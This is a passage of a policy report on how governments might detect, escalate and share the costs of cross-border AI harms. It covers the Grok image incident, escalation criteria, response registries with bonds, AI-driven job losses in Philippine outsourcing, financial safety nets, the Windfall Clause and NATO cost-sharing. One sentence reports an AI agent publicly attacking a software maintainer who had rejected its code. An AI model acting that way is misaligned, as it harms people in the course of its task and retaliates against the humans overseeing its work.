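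The second of these costs is real. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that in September the US Justice Department backed X's legal challenge to a €120 million EU fine. The fine was for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks, but the case gives a small country reason to expect US opposition if it penalises an American AI company.

Just Security proposes a standing network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. It also proposes agreements that oblige each government to make at least a minimum response. These agreements would have helped more with Grok, because governments could already see the images on a public social network but had no obligation to act for one another's benefit.

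Agreeing on the minimum would be harder than Just Security implies. It describes Grok as an easy case because child sexual abuse material is illegal everywhere, but many of the images showed adults, and laws on those images differ between countries. A first agreement might have to cover only images of children.

### When an incident should become international

Some governments have begun to define what counts as an AI emergency at home. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Separate Chinese guidelines for AI providers define four levels of severity. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules cover when a company must alert its own government,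 but governments also need to know when to alert one another.

In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for that decision. Officials would work through them in order and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. In the table, the answers for criteria 3 to 5 come from Gomez and colleagues, and the others are plausible readings of the facts.

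| Criterion | Question | Answer for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a model leak, or did its developer lose control? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Do related incidents share a cause? | Yes, thousands of people misused the same feature |
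| 5. Harm | Is the harm severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? | Yes in total, but not in any single category |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containment need international coordination? | Yes |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably, since people can keep and share copies |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided disaster reveal a wider weakness? | No, the harm had already happened |

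The fourth criterion changed the result. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, which is too low to escalate. Counting all the images together raised the harm to level 4 or 5, and because the incident also crossed borders, the result was "escalate". At its peak rate, Grok would have made a million images in about six days.

The fifth criterion is less convincing. When Gomez and colleagues compared the Grok incident with the definitions of each level, it reached level 3 in several categories of harm but no higher in any of them, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The definitions also do not cover distress or loss of dignity well. An official who followed them strictly would probably have issued an alert rather than escalated, so the "escalate" result for Grok depended partly on judgement.

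Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to nine other documented incidents. Counting Grok, they classed five of the ten as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The other four "escalate" cases were a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens. The other concerned an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

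Of the three discarded incidents, one was military, and in another, AI might have warned of a school shooting but did not cause it. The third was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the authorities stopped before anyone had confirmed that AI was involved. Discarding it may have been right, but investigators will often be unsure about AI's role in the first days of a serious plot, when a warning to other countries would be most useful.

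The test suggests that officials could use the criteria, but it cannot show how often they would be right. The team that wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results, without an independent list of correct answers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents are few and that other assessors might have judged them differently.

The criteria are still broader than those in some existing laws. California's law applies to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It has no rule for adding small incidents together, so Grok's images would not have qualified.

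Any system built around incidents will have difficulty handling continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm is always present and international, so it would set off the alarm every day or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the alarm when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks tolerate a normal level of fraud and investigate sudden increases. Developers would first have to measure the harm continuously and in the same way.

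The developer is usually the first to see that something is wrong. But Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the developer may not see what happens next. A company might know that someone had stolen a model without knowing how the thief was using it. Governments should be told about a few such events before anyone has confirmed harm, just as the World Health Organization requires countries to report a single case of smallpox. The developer has little reason to report voluntarily, since it would face embarrassment and perhaps a penalty, while other countries and companies would get most of the benefit. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory.

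An "escalate" result means that countries should coordinate, but even a perfect alarm would not determine which of them must do the work or who should pay for it.

### Why response capacity is scarce

Mengesha argued in March 2026 that response capacity is underfunded because a few actors bear the costs while many share the benefits, but also gave reasons less related to free-riding. Companies prefer vague plans because a published threshold limits what managers can do under competitive pressure and weakens the company's bargaining position with regulators. Setting a threshold is also risky, because one set too low causes false alarms that lead people to stop listening, and one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring the indicators takes staff and data every year, and without steady funding the checks become too infrequent to give timely warning.

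These reasons suggest different remedies. Money would pay for staff, but it would not remove a company's incentive to stay vague. Mengesha recommends addressing that incentive through precommitment, which means promising before a crisis what one will do if a stated event occurs.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would collect such promises. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with changing members would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of power grids and other vital services, and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario. Each plan would state what event would make the organization act, what it would do, and what staff and money it had set aside.

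A scenario based on Grok might describe an image tool that thousands of people are using to make fake nude images of strangers. The developer could promise to switch the tool off worldwide within 12 hours if outside researchers found more than a set number of these images. An app store could promise to suspend the app if the developer missed that deadline, and a regulator could name the official who would decide.

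The authority would then compare the plans and might find that the app store was waiting for the regulator, the regulator was waiting for a court, and nobody had promised to contact other countries. Participants would correct their plans and practise them in drills. The scenarios would change in response to lessons from drills and real incidents. The authority could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans, because the plans might help an attacker.

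To make the promises credible, Mengesha suggests that participants put up bonds, which they would lose if the event occurred and they failed to act. Let *c* be the cost of acting, *b* the participant's own benefit from acting, and *p* the chance that the authority can prove a failure to act. A bond of size *B* is large enough when

*B* ≥ (*c* − *b*)/*p*.

If switching off the tool would cost a developer $50 million but save it $10 million by protecting its reputation, the net cost would be $40 million. If the authority could prove half of all failures, the bond would have to be at least $80 million to deter the developer from breaking a serious promise.

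The bond would not make the company commit to a serious plan. A developer could file a plan with a very high threshold and an inexpensive response, keep that promise easily and never lose its bond. It would then be free-riding when it wrote the plan instead of during the crisis. Mengesha similarly warns that organisations may file detailed plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out.

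The proposal therefore also rewards good plans, for example with access to public computing power, the right to bid for government contracts or more lenient regulation. If a serious plan costs $5 million a year in standby staff, the rewards have to be worth more than that to the company. Rewards that large could deter companies from free-riding, but taxpayers in the registry's home country would be paying for a benefit that foreigners share. Lenient regulation looks like the most dangerous reward, because a company whose plan is good only on paper would be regulated less, leaving everyone less safe than before.

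Without the bonds and rewards, the registry would mainly expose free-riding. That would still be useful where the gap comes from inattention or doubt about what others will do. But exposure can also make free-riding easier. In the ten-country example, country A gains even if it is the only one paying for preparedness. If A files a plan to do so, the other nine can see that they don't need to contribute.

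Running the registry across borders would be even harder. Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic while governments distrust one another, and would start with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries such as the United States and Britain, or groups of companies. These registries would use compatible procedures so that they could be combined later. Mengesha leaves the details of the first steps to future work.

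The developer's home country could hold the bond and let partner governments see the plans. But the home government would then decide whether its own company had failed, and the Justice Department's support for X suggests it might be lenient. A partner could instead require developers to post a separate bond before selling in its market. That would work for the EU, but a small country would need to join with others to do the same.

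Governments are the hardest participants to hold to a promise. A national authority cannot easily fine its own finance ministry, and no foreign authority can fine it at all. Governments could deposit money with an international institution in advance, but those least willing to respond would also be least willing to deposit it.

### A first attempt to rank what governments need

Whoever runs a registry would also need to know which abilities are worth paying for. In August 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reported a pilot of a method that armed forces and disaster agencies already use. They imagine many crises and look for abilities that would help in a wide range of them, without first deciding which is most likely.

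The researchers wrote 28 scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each pairing of scenario and capability, they asked whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how effective the capability would be and how much it would harm third parties.

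Raters had time to assess only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most rules a government might use to set priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32%, the highest share.

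These numbers are very weak evidence. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, and they were often guessing, because many of the capabilities have never been used by any government in a real AI emergency. The other 52 capabilities might have ranked higher. Coordination's top place is not very surprising, since almost any crisis needs some coordination and the ranking rule favours capabilities that are useful across many scenarios. The researchers say they are not strongly committed to the ranking and present the results to illustrate the method.

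The contrast between coordination and containment makes sense even without the numbers. Officials in any country can agree on contacts and procedures at little cost. Containment requires someone to switch the system off, which is easiest for a government that has the computers on its territory. For the most capable models, that is usually the United States or China. Indonesia could block Grok for Indonesians, but only xAI or an authority with power over it could change Grok for everyone.

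The country that hosts the system would therefore be responsible for many decisive measures, even if the damage was occurring elsewhere. Its government might have to shut down a profitable domestic service to protect foreigners. It would be more likely to do so if it had promised to in advance and expected others to share the cost.

### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in March 2026, want governments to draft such promises now. They believe rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement nearly impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly remove the obstacles. Negotiators who started without a draft would probably miss the opportunity.

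The draft would fix the treaty's purpose, main obligations and general approach to enforcement, and governments could select other modules to suit the crisis. It would also contain agreed "red lines". Crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger a set procedure, such as reporting the threat.

Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend court-supervised national emergency powers that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs. AI safety institutes would gain a formal role in crises as well as in research. Allied countries would form rapid-response teams from the institutes' staff, and developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems.

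The main evidence for drafting treaties in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A US-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it, so they could move quickly when the politics changed. But Kigali amended a treaty that already had members, meetings and a fund to help poorer countries comply, all of which a new AI treaty would lack.

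WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, is a better guide to a fast emergency. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and caused about $8 billion in damage worldwide. A single researcher halted the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Stopping it was an almost pure best-shot good and needed no treaty. But some British hospitals shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. Contacts and procedures agreed beforehand could have prevented some of that harm.

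According to the study, not every crisis leads to cooperation. Cooperation is most likely when all the major powers suffer alike, experts agree on the cause and suitable institutions already exist, as in the 2008 financial crisis. The Grok case met few of these conditions, which may help explain why it led to many investigations but no international agreement. A crisis that mainly hurt poorer countries would also be less likely to lead to cooperation. In 2008, countries outside the negotiations had to accept rules that others wrote.

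### Leaving the bill until later

Wilkinson and colleagues propose leaving burden sharing until the treaty is ready to enter into force. The advantage is that diplomats can agree on a vocabulary, a list of contacts and a procedure for sharing evidence without asking their finance ministries for money. If they first had to agree on how to split the costs, they might never produce a draft.

A crisis could strike before countries have agreed who will pay to contain it. Suppose that containment costs $2 billion, and that each day of delay costs country A $300 million and country B $50 million. A week of argument would cost them $2.45 billion, more than containment itself. A's share of that loss would be $2.1 billion, so A would rather pay the whole bill at once than wait a week. B knows this, so it can offer very little.

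Governments should not count on an AI crisis to settle who pays for preparedness. COVID-19 did not settle it, despite several million deaths. During the pandemic, governments gave their own citizens priority for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement that followed left key provisions on finance and fair access either missing or non-binding, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge.

Delaying payment until an emergency is declared also discourages declarations, because a government that expects to pay has a reason to deny that there is an emergency. Suppose a response costs $100 million whether or not the emergency is real, and prevents $1 billion of losses if it is. For the group as a whole, declaring an emergency is worthwhile once the chance that it is real exceeds 10%.

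| Share of the losses prevented | Share of the bill | Chance at which the country would declare |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | Only if certain |
| 40% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% |

A country that pays a larger share of the response costs than its share of the losses waits too long to declare an emergency, and one that pays a smaller share declares too early. Only a country whose two shares match wants what is best for the group. If governments do not know their shares, each will guess, and they will argue about the evidence because they disagree about money.

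Letting a technical body declare the emergency would reduce this problem if the paying governments could not overrule it. AI safety institutes have the right expertise, but they are part of those governments. A panel drawn from several institutes, using public criteria like those of Gomez and colleagues, would be harder for any one government to pressure.

A treaty could also set a default scale of contributions, which would apply in an emergency until members agreed on something better. The scale could follow national income and cap what any country owed for a single emergency. Members would pay first and correct the shares later, when investigators had established who was at fault. Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty that committed them to even provisional payments, so the draft would probably have fewer supporters than the one Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. But those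 that signed would know what a declaration would cost them, and any member that thought its share unfair would have a reason to renegotiate before a crisis.

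## Job losses and financial shocks that cross borders

Job losses from AI may build up for years without a single event, such as a leaked model or a failing power grid, over which governments could declare an emergency. They can cross borders because companies in rich countries pay people elsewhere to do much of the office work that AI does well. If an American insurer uses a chatbot to answer its calls, the people who lose their jobs may live in Manila, and the Philippine government has no claim on the money the insurer saves.

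### What has happened to call-centre jobs

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts call-centre employment worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not done so in any quarter since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre work has stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT appeared, while other office work has continued to grow.

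Only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The Philippine contact centre industry reports that its workforce grew from 1.62 million people in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025 (Quiambao, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, 2026). The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) gives figures for outsourcing as a whole, and the revenue forecast below comes from Quiambao's *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (2026).

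| Philippine outsourcing | Reported for 2025 | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Contact-centre jobs | 1.68 million | 1.73 million in 2026 |
| All outsourcing jobs | About 1.9 million | At best 2.14 million in 2028, cut from 2.5 million |
| All outsourcing revenue | $40 billion | $43.3–50.5 billion in 2028 |

Under the most optimistic forecasts, revenue in the Philippine IT-BPM industry will rise by 26% between 2025 and 2028, but jobs by only 13%. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that job growth is already slowing while export revenue rises. The industry's outgoing head says its strategy has shifted from adding workers to developing AI skills and higher-value services (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

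The global decline and the Philippine growth could both be real. Companies in rich countries may have closed their own call centres and sent the remaining calls to the Philippines, and the Philippine figures include some work that doesn't involve telephones. The 4% growth is harder to reconcile with Revelio Labs' finding that call centres have stalled across middle-income countries. Either the Philippines is taking work from the others, or one of the counts is wrong. The Philippine count comes from an industry association, which has an interest in reporting growth.

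None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The Straits Times points out that the industry might have hired more people without it. It also cites a 2025 study in which AI helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, which could attract new clients or let a company manage with fewer staff. AI may even send more work abroad by removing language barriers. Fortune mentions earlier research in which an automatic translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. American politicians have also proposed discouraging companies from using foreign call centres, and some clients may be holding back because of those proposals.

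So far, job losses from AI look gradual rather than sudden. New workers may be affected first. A Stanford study of American payrolls, reported by The Straits Times, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. Companies expect larger changes. According to Revelio Labs, the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%, but this is a forecast from a business that sells such services.

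### Where the savings go

An example with invented figures shows who would gain and lose. An American insurer pays a Philippine contractor with 1,000 employees $20 million a year to answer calls. The insurer then gives half the calls to an American developer's AI system, which costs $4 million a year and earns the developer $1 million in profit. The United States taxes company profits at 21%.

| Millions of dollars a year | Before | After |
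|---|---|---|
| Insurer's payments to the Philippines | 20 | 10 |
| Philippine wages | 8 | 4 |
| Philippine tax revenue | 2 | 1 |
| Insurer's total cost of answering calls | 20 | 14 |
| US tax on the additional profits | 0 | 1.5 |

The two American companies gain $7 million before tax, more than enough to replace the $4 million in lost wages. The US government collects $1.5 million more in tax, while the Philippine government collects $1 million less just as 500 people need its help. If the workers lived in Ohio, the government that taxed the profits would also help pay their unemployment benefits.

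A training place for a worker who loses a job to AI is a private good. Other countries would gain little from it even if they shared the cost, so free-riding does not explain why nobody abroad pays for it. Other countries have more at stake if job losses become large enough to cause a financial crisis. The Philippines earns $40 billion a year from outsourcing, so a 10% fall would leave it with $4 billion less in foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. A country that cannot pay its debts also harms its lenders and trading partners, so preventing such a crisis is closer to a public good.

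### How a fall in AI shares could spread

Countries with no AI industry and no call centres are also exposed, because investors who lose money elsewhere can withdraw their money from these countries. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported.

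A larger fall could lead investors to sell assets they considered risky, including the bonds and currencies of poorer countries. Those countries would then pay more to borrow, and their dollar debts would become harder to repay as their currencies fell. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that shares in AI companies looked expensive and that a sharp correction could spill over into Britain's financial system.

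The IMF's *The Global Financial Safety Net* (2025) estimates that a sharp reversal of international capital flows, whatever the cause, could create about 50% more demand for emergency finance than the worst year of the 2008 financial crisis. The paper does not model a crash in AI shares. In 2008 and 2020, the largest economies also cut interest rates and spent heavily, which helped countries that had contributed nothing. High public debt may prevent the largest economies from doing as much next time.

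The AI boom itself harms outsiders, because data centres have bought so many memory chips that phones have become more expensive. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% that year. It also expected shipments of phones costing less than $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. For many people in poorer countries, a cheap phone is their only computer. A crash would probably ease the chip shortage, so it could make phones cheaper in the same countries that it cut off from credit.

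### The Global Financial Safety Net

The Global Financial Safety Net is the money that countries can draw on when foreign finance dries up. It has four layers.

| Layer | How it works | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | A country holds foreign currency and gold, and can use them at once | $14 trillion |
| Currency swap lines | One central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for that bank's own | $2.2 trillion |
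| Regional funds | A group of countries, usually neighbours, promise to lend to any member in trouble | $1.3 trillion |
| IMF lending | Nearly every country contributes, and borrowers usually have to change their policies | $1 trillion |

The IMF estimates the last three layers together at $4.5 trillion, and the figure for swap lines is what remains after subtracting the other two. Only the regional funds and the IMF pool money from many countries. They account for about an eighth of the total, and the IMF concludes that the safety net relies heavily on unpooled resources.

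Pooling reserves is cheaper because countries rarely need help at the same time. If ten countries each have a 10% chance of needing $10 billion in any year, they must hold $100 billion in total to cover themselves separately. If their crises are independent, no more than three will need help in almost 99% of years, so a shared fund of $30 billion would nearly always be enough. But if an AI-driven shock hits all ten together, the fund can rescue only three. A regional fund for countries that all depend on outsourcing would have this weakness.

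Countries therefore have some reason to save alone by holding reserves, like the players who bought private protection in the laboratory games. Holding reserves costs emerging economies about 0.4% of their national income a year, because the safe foreign assets they hold earn less than they pay to borrow. Large holders also push down the return on those assets, which makes saving more expensive for everyone else. Low-income countries most need a buffer, but those that can borrow on markets pay 4–6 percentage points more than emerging economies to hold reserves.

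The United States, China, the euro area, Japan, Britain, Canada and Switzerland are the best protected. The first five issue the main reserve currencies, and the last two have unlimited swap lines with the US Federal Reserve. Because the United States and China are also the two leading AI powers, an AI-driven shock is most likely to begin in countries that can absorb it. Those countries may feel little urgency about helping less protected ones.

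Twenty-four low-income countries have reserves that would pay for less than three months of imports. Few low-income countries have swap lines or belong to a large regional fund, so most rely on the IMF. *Geopolitics on the Rise, IMF on the Decline* (Mühlich, Zucker-Marques and Fritz, 2026) finds that Africa has the clearest gap in both swap lines and regional funds. African Union leaders endorsed a regional fund in February 2025, but it needs money before it can lend.

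The closest the IMF comes to simulating an AI shock is a scenario about digital finance. In it, economies with highly developed financial systems lose access to foreign money about as severely as in their worst past episodes, and the resulting defaults spread through trade and lending. The global financial safety net had enough money in total, though with less to spare than in the IMF's three other scenarios. That total is misleading because it includes reserves, such as China's, that do not help countries like Malawi. Country by country, emerging economies had the largest unmet needs in dollars, and more than half of low-income countries could have too little cover. These estimates assume that countries will spend 80% of their reserves, but in 2020 only 6 of 87 emerging economies let theirs fall by more than 20%, partly because heavy spending can frighten investors.

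The Philippines would be in a better position than most of Africa. It belongs to the Chiang Mai Initiative, through which 14 Asian economies have promised one another up to $240 billion. But they have never used it, so nobody knows how quickly the money would arrive.

Access also depends on politics. In 2025 the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line and made its support depend on how the government's allies did in an election, as Mühlich and colleagues describe. A country that has quarrelled with Washington over AI rules could hardly rely on the same help. The IMF depends less on any one government's goodwill, but it plans to reduce the emergency loans it offers without policy conditions. During the pandemic, the limit on these loans for most low-income countries rose to 150% of their contribution to the IMF. It will return to 100%, or possibly less, from 2027.

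Even a generous loan would not suit a country whose outsourcing industry was disappearing. The safety net lends governments money to get through a temporary shortage of foreign currency, and they repay it afterwards. If the call-centre work never came back, the country would have to repay the loan without the income from that work.

### The Windfall Clause

Money from a share of AI profits would not have to be repaid. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI developers to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of world output. In their example, a company pledges nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher.

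World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the obligation would begin when a developer's annual profits reached about $120 billion. A developer that earned $200 billion in profit would owe only $0.8 billion. One that earned $2 trillion, far more than any company ever has, would owe about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profits. Signing costs little today because such profits are unlikely, and O'Keefe and colleagues hoped this would make companies willing to commit early.

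The windfall clause might also make development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to an earlier model of an AI race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows development, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. If *e* is 0.5, losing is half as bad as a disaster.

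Take a leader whose capability is 0.2 above its nearest rival's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win with just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth about 0.4 to the rival and losing only 0.3, so it would cut its safety and overtake. The leader has to keep lowering its own safety until the rival gains nothing by overtaking. That happens at 0.4, when winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the rival. In general, with a lead of Δ smaller than *e*, the leader's safety is

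*s* = Δ/*e*.

A clause shrinks the gap between winning and losing because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that both companies value. If they pledge a share *τ*, and *w* measures how bad a donation is to them on the same scale as *e*, the leader behaves as though *e* had fallen to

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*).

The table applies this formula to the example, with *w* set at 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
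|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8.5% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both companies gain by pledging, even though the winner gives most of the prize away, because they are much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. Bova and colleagues find that the gain is usually larger when the race is more dangerous, and that companies would rarely want to abandon an early pledge after learning who was ahead.

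The second row of the table shows a serious problem for the original proposal. A company with $2 trillion in profits would pledge 8.5% on the 2020 scale, which barely changes the danger in this example. The pledges that make the race safe are much larger, so it would be much harder to get companies to sign them.

The model's assumptions also favour the clause. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one Chinese or American company could block it by refusing. The companies must also place some value on the causes, though not necessarily a high one. In the example, a pledge can benefit the leader as long as *w* is below about 0.71, meaning that the leader values a donated dollar at more than about 29 cents. A company already far enough ahead to be completely safe would only lose by signing. The winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts, as O'Keefe and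 colleagues recognised.

For a worker in Manila, the greater difficulty is that the payment may come too late. A developer can replace a great many people before it makes $120 billion a year, or even while it is still losing money. When a payment did come, it would reach other countries only if whoever chose the causes sent it there.

### Taxes and public funds

Newer proposals would collect money sooner by taxing companies without waiting for extraordinary profits. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year into a fund, mostly in shares. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a "token tax" that would give governments perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model. Neither plan would necessarily help foreigners, because Altman's fund would pay adult American citizens and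 a government that collected a token tax could spend it all at home.

Under an existing OECD proposal, a quarter of the largest multinational companies' profits above 10% of revenue would become taxable in the countries where their customers are. An AI developer with $50 billion in revenue and $15 billion in profit would have $2.5 billion of that profit reassigned to those countries. The plan cannot take effect without the United States, which rejected the underlying agreement in January 2025.

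| Design | Who would receive the money | Would it reach the displaced worker in Manila? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Causes chosen by the clause's managers | Possibly, but only after enormous profits |
| American wealth fund | Adult American citizens | No |
| National token tax | The government that collects it | Only if that government gives it away |
| Tax where the customers are | Governments of countries that buy AI | Mostly not, because the customer is American |

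Taxing companies where their customers are, as in the last row, would help the Philippines when Filipinos use AI. But the insurer that replaced its Philippine contractor is an American customer of an American developer, so all the tax would stay in the United States. An exporting country can therefore lose an industry to AI and receive none of the tax, because the AI was sold elsewhere.

The proposed UN fund for AI is designed to send money abroad, but it would depend on voluntary contributions from governments or companies. Insurance might be a better way to cover lost export income. The IMF notes that some countries already buy contracts that pay automatically after a natural disaster or a fall in commodity prices. A similar contract could pay when a country's outsourcing earnings fell by, say, 15% in a year. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused the losses, which would be almost impossible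 for any single job. Private insurers might charge too much for a risk that could hit many countries at once, so richer governments would probably have to subsidise the premiums.

### Whose duty is it to help?

Many people would say that each government should look after its own workers. Companies often change suppliers and do not normally support the ones they leave. Philippine call centres grew partly by taking over work that Americans used to do, and the Philippines did not compensate those Americans. A national government also knows its own labour market better than a foreign donor does. The Straits Times article recommends paid apprenticeships, and training that the government judges by whether people find and keep jobs. The Philippines could organise both without an international agreement.

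One could reply that those who cause a loss and profit from it have a responsibility to help repair it. This argument is weaker here than when a company releases an unsafe system, because the developer in the example has only sold a cheaper service. If selling a cheaper service meant owing compensation to the people it displaced, companies would have owed it for outsourcing too.

A better argument is that a government's duty to help its own workers assumes it can afford to, and AI may move the profits to a country where that government cannot tax them. A middle-income country could probably still manage if the losses were slow, especially if the industry kept growing. A low-income country could not manage if it lost a main source of foreign currency within a year or two. Rich countries would then also have a selfish reason to help, since their own banks and exporters would share the losses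 from a default.

The case for compensation would be much stronger if the United States restricted foreign call centres while its companies were replacing them with AI. Losing work to a better product is ordinary competition, but the restrictions would also stop Philippine companies from competing for the work that remained.

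## How NATO, the ozone fund and COVAX divided costs

The windfall promises and AI taxes have not been put into practice, but governments have spent decades paying jointly for other kinds of protection. NATO's members maintain their own armed forces and promise to defend one another. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay poorer ones to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX tried to buy vaccines for the whole world with pooled money.

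### Why the largest ally pays the most

In the early 1960s the United States spent a larger part of its income on defence than most of its European allies did, although those allies were much closer to the Soviet Union. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that national self-interest was enough to explain the difference, which some people had attributed to Americans being more responsible.

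Their model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each buys defence until another unit would be worth less to it than it costs. Forces that deter an attack on one ally also protect the other, so each can count the other's forces as its own. Big wants more defence than Little does, so once Big has bought as much as it wants, Little has no reason to buy any.

Some invented figures illustrate the effect. When the allies already have *q* units of defence between them, another unit is worth 20 − *q* to Little and 40 − 2*q* to Big, which has twice as many people. Each unit costs 18. Alone, Little would buy 2 units and Big 11. As allies, Big still buys 11, but Little buys none, because a twelfth unit would be worth only about 9 to it. Big therefore pays the whole cost for two thirds of the benefit. The alliance also has too little defence, since another unit would be worth about 27 to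 the two countries together, and they should keep buying until they have 14.

In practice, allies rarely cut their forces to nothing. Free protection from allies makes a country better off, and the country usually spends part of that gain on more defence. In an all-out war, it may spend the whole gain on defence. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944, even as the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. An alliance may therefore share its costs more evenly when the danger is greatest.

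Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. The correlation between a country's rank by income and its rank by share of income spent was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This was unlikely to be chance, but there were many exceptions. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7%, partly to suppress an independence movement in Angola. At the United Nations, larger countries similarly came closer to paying their full quotas.

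### Splitting the cost of each addition

NATO paid for shared pipelines, supply depots and similar facilities differently, with members agreeing in advance what percentage each would pay. The shares below come from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for the same 14 members in 1960.

| Share of the NATO total | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 63% | 0.5% |
| Military budgets | 74% | 0.3% |
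| Shared facilities | 37% | 2.2% |

Norway paid the full cost of every soldier it added to its own army, while its 13 allies shared the benefit. It paid about 2% of the cost of each addition to the pipelines, and the allies paid the rest. Across the alliance, smaller members spent a larger share of their income than bigger members on these facilities, but a smaller share on armed forces.

Fixed percentages were probably not the only reason. The facilities were in continental Europe, and the host countries eventually owned them. The facilities were also cheap compared with an army, so a small country could gain some prestige by offering to pay more.

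In the Atlantis example, if Little pays a third of the cost and Big pays two thirds, each unit costs Little 6 and Big 12. Both countries then want 14 units, which is the best total for the two together. How much each country gains from the split depends on which units it covers. In the table, net benefit is the value of all the defence a country enjoys, minus what it pays.

| Arrangement | Units of defence | Big's net benefit | Little's net benefit |
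|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | Big 11, Little 2 | 121 | 2 |
| Alliance, each decides alone | 11, all from Big | 121 | 159.5 |
| Alliance, they split the whole cost | 14 | 196 | 98 |
| Alliance, they split only the last 3 units | 14 | 130 | 164 |

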